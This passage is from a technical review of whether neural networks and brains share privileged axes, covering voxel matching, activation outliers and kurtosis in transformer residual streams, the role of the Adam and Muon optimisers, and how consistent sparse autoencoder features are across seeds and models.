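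specialisation = (original score − random score) / (principal-component score − random score),

which is 0 if the original axes are no better than random ones and 1 if they are as good as the principal components.

Some transformers reached the level of the principal components even though their layer outputs had no nonlinearity. This level is high because principal components pack as much of the variance as possible into the first few dimensions. Among transformers with the same architecture, those trained to match images with text, or trained on images without labels, had more specialised units than those trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

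A ReLU at a layer's output is therefore not necessary for special axes. The language-model result supports this, because the residual stream has no such nonlinearity either. But neither result shows that nonlinearities have no effect. A transformer still applies one to the hidden units inside each layer, and these units contribute to the layer's output. Robinson and Bonner mention another possible cause, an optimiser that adjusts each weight separately. If this is right, brains could acquire special axes from how they learn, not only from how their neurons fire.

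The experiment does not quite test whether brains and networks share axes, because it never pairs a unit with a voxel. Suppose one voxel carries position and another carries colour. Network X has a matching unit for each voxel, and network Y is a rotated version of X. Half of X's units predict one voxel perfectly and the other not at all, for an average correlation of 0.5, while half of Y's units predict both with a correlation of 0.71. Y therefore looks more specialised by this measure, even though only X shares the voxels' axes. A high score means that the brain-related information sits on relatively few units, but a network can share axes with the brain and still score low.

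This difference may also explain an apparent conflict with earlier results. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla found that rotation barely changed the one-to-one score between copies of a vision transformer. A few special units could carry most of the brain-related information without much effect on an average over the whole layer.

### Shared directions that need not be axes

Brains and networks can have features in common without sharing axes. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks that differed in architecture, task and training data. The dimensions that recurred across networks also best matched human brain scans. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

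These dimensions are directions, so if position is one of them, X and Y both contain it. The result is good evidence that networks and brains represent some of the same things, but it isn't evidence for or against any unit or neuron being devoted to them. The same is true of an analysis of the Natural Scenes Dataset in which people's visual responses shared many dimensions, but only up to a rotation.

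Language models behave similarly. Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, searched language models for the directions that best predict brain responses to spoken language, measured with scans and with electrodes inside the skull. Between 1% and 3% of the dimensions were enough for full predictive accuracy. These directions generalised to new participants and, less well, to other data sets. Matching that accuracy took many more principal components, so the directions that best predict brain responses are not simply those with the most variance.

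The small number may not result from learning, since Finn's comparison included models with random weights. It may partly reflect how few dimensions of brain activity researchers can measure reliably. More importantly, 20 directions can involve all 1,000 units, so the number of directions can be small even if the axes are completely arbitrary.

Some evidence suggests that people share geometry more than tuning. *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex* compared recordings from 244 electrode contacts in 19 patients, in three groups. The most consistent code across individuals was relational, consisting of the distances between activity patterns. However, electrodes rarely sit in exactly corresponding places in different people, so single contacts are hard to match even if the underlying neurons have the same tuning. The distances depend less on any one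 contact.

### Voxels, neurons and noise

A voxel contains many thousands of neurons, and its axis can differ from theirs. Suppose a share *f* of the neurons in a voxel respond to position and the rest to colour. The voxel's average response is *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*, and its correlation with position is

*f* / √(*f*² + (1 − *f*)²).

This is 0.97 if 80% of the neurons respond to position and 0.71 if half do. If the two kinds of neuron were scattered at random, nearly every large voxel would contain about half of each, and the scan would not show the neurons' separate axes. Shared axes among voxels therefore require neurons with similar tuning to lie near one another.

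Averaging can also make a voxel respond to a single feature when none of its neurons does. If half of a voxel's neurons respond like unit 1 of Y and half like unit 2, the colour terms cancel and the average is *a*/√2. The voxel then responds only to position, although every neuron in it responds to both position and colour. Agreement between two people's voxels is therefore evidence about the layout of their cortex as much as about the tuning of single neurons.

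Noise lowers matching scores even when the axes agree perfectly. If a fraction *r* of a voxel's variance comes from the stimulus and the rest is independent noise, its correlation with a perfectly matching network unit is √*r*. With *r* = 0.25, the highest possible score is 0.5 between a voxel and a network unit, and 0.25 between two people's voxels that are equally noisy.

Kapoor and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out the worst-matching voxels. They compared two participants from the Natural Scenes Dataset in six parts of the early visual cortex, from V1 to V3. As expected, the average correlation rose when they matched a smaller fraction of the voxels. The more informative result was that the remaining voxels also had higher noise ceilings, a measure of how reliably a voxel responds to repeats of the same image, although the matching procedure had not used this information. A second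 pair of participants gave the same result. Partial matching also aligned corresponding areas of different brains more precisely than ordinary soft matching.

Researchers often correct for noise by treating the accuracy with which one person's brain activity predicts another's as the highest score a model could be expected to reach. *Representation biases* (2025) cautions that two people may have highly similar representations even if they share only some of their features. If the shared features dominate the activity, a model can reach that score without representing the others.

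Unequal noise can even produce a false positive in a rotation test. Suppose two people each have one clean voxel that carries *a* and one voxel that contains only noise. Matching the clean voxels gives a correlation of 1 and matching the noisy ones gives 0, for an average of 0.5. Rotating one person's voxels by 45 degrees spreads the noise over both and lowers the average to 0.35. The original axes look special only because the noise was confined to one of them. Rotating a network instead of the voxels avoids this problem.

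## Language models and learned dictionaries of features

De Varda and colleagues found that the axes of a language model's residual stream match voxels in the brain better than random axes do, although nothing in the architecture favours those axes. The stream holds one list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that the layers read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, which can absorb a rotation without changing what the model computes. Yamins and Nayebi later formalised this argument. If the orientation after training were random, a large feature would spread over all *d* units, with about 1/√*d* of its size on each, or about 3% in a stream of 1,280 units.

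Tim Dettmers reported that a few units in large language models reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other unit. Elhage and colleagues reproduced these outliers in a model with 200 million parameters, counting any activation above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 units produced at least one outlier over about 131,000 tokens.

### Kurtosis as a test for special axes

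To avoid relying on a threshold, Elhage and colleagues turned to kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token with activations x₁, …, x_d, whose mean over the units is μ and whose variance is σ²,

kurtosis = (1/*d*) Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴.

They averaged the kurtosis over many tokens. The reference value is 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian distribution. A standard way to draw a random direction in *d*-dimensional space is to draw *d* independent Gaussian numbers and rescale them. If every feature lies along a random direction, a token's activations are a sum of such vectors and look like Gaussian samples. A single outlier can greatly increase the kurtosis. If 999 units have Gaussian activations with a standard deviation of 1 and one unit is at 20, the kurtosis is about 83.

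Kurtosis was far above 3 in the trained model but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations, which is clear evidence of axis alignment in the residual stream.

A kurtosis of 3 would not have proved that the network has no special axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that features with Gaussian activity would give a value of 3 even if each had its own axis. Special axes can also push the value below 3. For example, a network with 1,000 units like those of network X, each independently +1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 1, and a random rotation raises it to about 3. Comparing the kurtosis with that of rotated activations is therefore safer than comparing it with 3. Neither comparison shows whether another network has the same axes or whether a person could interpret them.

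### Tracing the outliers to the optimizer

LayerNorm is the only step between layers that depends on the axes, because it subtracts the mean and applies a separate learned scale to each unit. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that does not subtract the mean and uses a single learned scale for all units. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations had tails at least as heavy.

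Another suspect was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so keeping large and small features on separate units might reduce errors. But when the researchers rotated all the weights of a trained model, its loss barely changed. They then trained two models with random rotations built in:

- In the first, every layer read from and wrote to the stream through the same rotation. Kurtosis in the stream fell to about 3, but the activations inside the layers, after the rotation, were as heavy-tailed as in an ordinary model.
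- In the second, every read and write had its own rotation. Kurtosis in the stream was again about 3, and only slight tails remained inside the layers.

Both models learned as well as the original, so a transformer does not need special axes in its residual stream to perform well. The outliers followed the coordinates in which the layers store their weights, and large ones appeared only when all the layers used the same coordinates.

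That pointed to Adam, the standard method for adjusting weights. Adam keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradient and another, *v*, of its squared gradient, and changes the weight by

−η*m* / (√*v* + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε a small constant. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (10, 1). On the first step, dividing each entry by its own size gives a step proportional to (1, 1). If one first rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees, with the same Q that turns X into Y, the gradient becomes (7.8, 6.4). Adam again takes a step proportional to (1, 1), which in the old coordinates is (√2, 0). The choice of coordinates has changed the direction of learning. Ordinary gradient descent would follow (10, 1) in either case.

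Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam only by ruling out other causes. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this directly by training the same 12-million-parameter language model once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. They report that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. The second run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which makes this method impractical for large models. The results are strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers in that model, but they leave open how Adam's repeated steps make a few units so large.

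### Outlier features and normalisation

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, studied the same phenomenon because it interferes with rounding a model's numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which companies often do to make the model cheaper to run. A few units with very large values force coarser rounding for all the others.

Their kurtosis is not the one above. They first compute each unit's root mean square over all inputs, sⱼ, and then take

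*K* = (1/*d*) Σⱼ sⱼ⁴ / ((1/*d*) Σⱼ sⱼ²)².

*K* is 1 if all units are equally large and approaches *d* if one unit dominates. When unit 1 of network X is ten times larger than unit 2, *K* is 1.96, close to its maximum of 2. A 45-degree rotation lowers it to 1. In a wide layer, *K* is about 1 + 2/*D* for random axes, where *D* is the effective number of dimensions. This is at most 3, so a value well above 3 is a sign of special axes.

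The two versions can give opposite results. Suppose each of 1,000 units carries one feature that is active on a random 1% of inputs. About ten units are active for any one input, so the kurtosis of a typical row is about 98. But every unit has the same average size, so *K* is 1, the lowest possible value, even though every feature lies exactly on an axis. A low *K* therefore rules out outlier units but not axis-aligned features.

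He and colleagues also derived an identity that connects *K* to the geometry of the representation. If X has *n* rows and an average squared activation of 1, then

*n*²*d* · *K* + Σ_{i≠j} (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = ‖XXᵀ‖².

The right-hand side of the identity does not change under rotation. It is large when the network gives many inputs nearly the same representation, and the left-hand side must then be large too, through either outlier units or correlations between units. In models trained with Adam, layers with more similar inputs did tend to have larger outliers. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the identity does not determine which of the two terms grows. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam cannot easily increase the correlations because it adjusts each weight separately, so it inflates single units instead.

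One remedy is the optimizer SOAP, which rotates the weights into coordinates that it computes from the gradients, applies Adam there and rotates back. Another is to remove normalisation layers such as LayerNorm from the transformer and keep training stable by other means, which He and colleagues call the Outlier Protected block. They tried both on language models with 125 million parameters. The table gives the average *K* over the layers and the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after rounding to 8 bits. Before rounding, the perplexity was between 14.6 and 15.4 for all six models.

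| Transformer block | *K*, AdamW | *K*, SOAP | Rounded perplexity, AdamW | Rounded perplexity, SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 | 5.1 | 59.0 | 16.4 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 1.2 | 15.6 | 14.9 |

Switching from AdamW, a common variant of Adam, to SOAP lowered both *K* and the rounded perplexity with every block. Replacing the standard block also lowered the rounded perplexity with either optimizer, but with SOAP, the gated attention block had a higher *K* than the standard block.

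He and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding that LayerNorm was not responsible, since the outliers appeared even with a normalisation that had no learned scales. Such a normalisation treats every rotation alike, so it cannot determine which axes the outliers align with. It can probably still enlarge outliers whose direction is set by the optimizer, which would resolve the apparent contradiction between this finding and the effect of the block.

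### Muon and models without outliers

Muon, a newer optimizer, averages the gradient of a whole weight matrix over recent steps and factors the result as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ contains the singular values. It then updates the weights with UVᵀ. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes Adam as adapting the step size for each weight and Muon as adapting it for each singular direction. Rotating the rows and columns of the gradient rotates U and V with them, and so rotates the update. *Muon-C* (2026) uses this property to show that such rotations cannot change the direction of the step.

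Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that Muon alone hardly reduced outliers. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon. The Muon model still favoured the axes because its normalisation layers had a separate learned scale for each unit and Adam still trained the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors.

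Park and colleagues therefore gave each normalisation layer a single scale and added a learned matrix next to the embeddings that could spread outliers over many units. Excess kurtosis was 67 or 703 with only one of these changes and 0.04 with both. The model with both changes stayed free of outliers when they extended training to a trillion tokens.

If several parts of a model can each produce outliers, removing one of them changes little while the others remain. The earlier experiment with LayerNorm showed that its learned scales were not necessary for outliers in a model trained with Adam, but they may still have been sufficient to produce them.

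The question matters for current models because several large ones were trained with Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as examples, and Kimi K2 used a variant called MuonClip. According to *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), every disclosed optimizer among 28 top-ranked language models is a variant of Adam or Muon, and the Muon variants are paired with AdamW for the bias terms. These models may have outliers too, since a small axis-dependent part was enough to produce them in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

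Using Muon only late in training has a less consistent effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models refined with the two optimizers. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks but slightly higher kurtosis on at least one other.

Even if a model's residual stream has no outliers, single units may be worth studying in the hidden layers of its MLPs, where Yamins and Nayebi expect shared axes.

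### Learning new axes with a sparse autoencoder

An axis can be special without carrying a single feature, because a model in superposition stores more features than it has units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the features' own directions and gives each one a new unit, called a latent. It turns an activation vector **h** into a longer list **z** of latent activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds **h** from that list:

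**z** = ReLU(W_enc **h** + b_enc), **ĥ** = W_dec **z** + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction in activation space that belongs to one latent. Training minimises

L = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second, a penalty weighted by α, encourages the use of few latents. The columns of W_dec have length 1 because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the latents small and the columns long. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input.

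Suppose two networks, A and B, each store four features, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, in two units. Exactly one feature is active at a time, and all four are equally common.

| Active feature | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *q* | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| *r* | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *s* | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In A, *p* is opposite *r*, and in B, *p* is opposite *q*. The networks have the same features, but the best matching of their units gives a correlation of only 0.5. Unlike the difference between X and Y, the difference between A and B does not disappear if rotations are allowed. Linear CKA and the mean canonical correlation are also 0.5, because no linear map turns one network into the other.

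An SAE with four latents solves the problem. In A, its latents can use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so that each is active for one feature. The same directions work in B, with different features assigned to them, and matching the latents of the two SAEs gives a correlation of 1.

The sparsity term selects these directions. With α = 0.1, the best loss per input is about 0.098. Turning the four directions by 45 degrees would make every input need two latents and raise the best loss to about 0.136. The axes of the original units do not affect this choice, because rotating **h** and the SAE's weights in the same way leaves the latents and the loss unchanged. SAEs could therefore find shared features in two residual streams whose units have nothing in common.

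Longon and colleagues found that SAEs usually raised the soft matching score in small networks. They also report higher regression scores between trained vision networks, and between those networks and brains, when SAE latents replaced the original units. As the example with A and B shows, the ReLU can raise a regression score by separating features that no weighted sum of the units can separate. Part of the gain could also come from having many more predictors, so a random nonlinear expansion of the same size would be a useful control.

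### Features that change with the random seed

If SAEs recover the features that a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They computed the best one-to-one matching between the two SAEs' latents twice, once using the cosine similarity of the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

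In one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared between runs, compared with 30% of about 131,000 latents in Llama 3 8B. The proportion of latents found in only one run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents still appeared in just one.

Some unshared latents were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe what activates each latent, and scored how well the description separated texts that activated it from texts that did not. One unshared latent, whose description scored 0.91, responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.27 and responded mostly to punctuation. A researcher who trained only the second SAE could have missed the legal feature.

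Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They measure consistency with a pairwise version of the mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which compares a dictionary with a second dictionary instead of known factors, and uses the cosine similarity of decoder vectors instead of correlation. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached 0.80. Chance doesn't explain this score, since the best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. This estimate uses Joshi and colleagues' approximation for random codes, with the 768 entries of a decoder vector in place of the inputs.

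Much of the apparent conflict comes from the settings and the scoring rules. Song and colleagues report that about 83% of their matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, which is a looser standard than requiring 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. They also used half as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs agree more. Song and colleagues also tuned each type of SAE for the highest PW-MCC, which is a fair way to show what researchers can achieve but is weaker evidence about the SAEs they usually train.

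Common latents were more consistent than rare ones. The average similarity was 0.96 for the few latents that were active most often and 0.51 for the rarest. Matched latents with higher similarity also had more similar descriptions. A language model rated the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10, and the ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with a latent similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

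### When a dictionary is unique

Song and colleagues use a theorem about sparse codes to explain why consistency is possible. A dictionary meets the "spark condition" if no two different lists of latent values, each with at most *k* active latents, produce the same activation vector. Two dictionaries that meet this condition and reconstruct the data perfectly with *k* active latents must be the same up to order and scale, provided the data contain enough different combinations of active latents.

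For *m* latents with *k* active at a time, the number of examples in the theorem is *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* latents from *m*. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, that exceeds 10³⁶⁰. That many examples are sufficient but not necessary. In a test with 16 known features, three of them active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but TopK SAEs recovered the features with an MCC of 0.97 from 50,000 examples. SAEs with the usual penalty reached 0.63.

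Recovery got worse when the number of latents didn't match the number of true features. With 160 latents for 80 features, the MCC with the true features was 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77, because the spare latents allowed different near-copies in each run. With 80 latents for 800 features, the MCC with the true features was 0.75 and agreement between runs was 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so real SAEs could have too many latents, too few, or too many for common features and too few for rare ones.

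### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. For every latent, they measured the share of other runs that contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

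Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensates for how rarely the unstable latents are active. Unstable latents more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Longer training reduced their number, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

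The directions of individual unstable latents did not recur across runs, but the subspace they spanned in one run explained the unstable directions of another run almost as well as that run's own subspace did. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the runs often find the same region of activation space but arrive at different axes within it, much as X and Y do.

They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had their own directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2. The unstable directions in GPT-2 have an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any direction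 on average. Close agreement between runs is therefore most informative for much smaller subspaces.

Their comparison of SAE types also bears on a disagreement between the two earlier papers. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent than SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty. In the later comparison, the ReLU SAEs were more consistent on GPT-2.

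| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. The SAEs in the first two rows reconstruct the activations about equally well, so poorer reconstruction does not explain why the ReLU version is more stable. The ReLU version does, however, use almost three times as many active latents. On Pythia, many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were hardly ever active, and these lowered the average. The ranking may therefore depend on how well training keeps latents in use.

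Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting latents were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still get high scores. The trained and untrained models could therefore be distinguished by recurrence but not by readability.

### Comparing dictionaries across models

Comparing SAEs from different models is harder because a decoder vector is a list of weights on one model's units. The direction for position is (1, 0) in network X and (0.71, 0.71) in network Y, so the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.71 even though both networks represent position perfectly. In two wide models with unrelated axes, the similarity would be close to 0.

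*Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) nevertheless used cosine similarities to compare image networks trained separately on brain scans of different groups. At a threshold of 0.8, the networks for adults and children with brain tumours shared 59% of latents, and those for adults with tumours and healthy people shared 36%. Agreement this high would be surprising if the networks had started from unrelated random weights, but they may have started from the same pretrained weights, which would make their units correspond from the start. Identical starting weights for the SAEs could also inflate the score. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about an earlier comparison of neighbouring layers in Gemma 2, where all the SAEs had the same seed.

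Lan and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in language models with a two-step method. They first paired latents from different models when their activations on the same text were correlated, which does not require the models' units to correspond. They then put each model's decoder vectors for the paired latents into a matrix, with one row per pair, and compared the matrices using SVCCA and RSA.

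The matching step tests whether the models have the same features, and the second step tests whether they arrange those features in the same way, meaning that features with similar directions in one model also have similar directions in the other. The second step's score is high if one arrangement is a rotation of the other, so it cannot show that features lie on the same units. The score still depends on the pairing, because shuffling the pairs would destroy the correspondence between rows.

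Networks A and B show that the two steps can give opposite results. Their latents match perfectly, but SVCCA on the decoder vectors gives 0.5, and RSA with Euclidean distances gives −0.5, because the pairs of features that are opposite in one network are at right angles in the other. A high score in the second step applies only to the matched latents, so if a filter removes weakly correlated pairs, the share of latents that remain is as important as the score.

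Differences between seeds limit what a comparison of SAEs across models can show. If two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds share 42% of their latents, a similar figure for two different models could mean that the models have nearly all their features in common. Training two SAEs on each model and matching their latents would provide the missing baseline.
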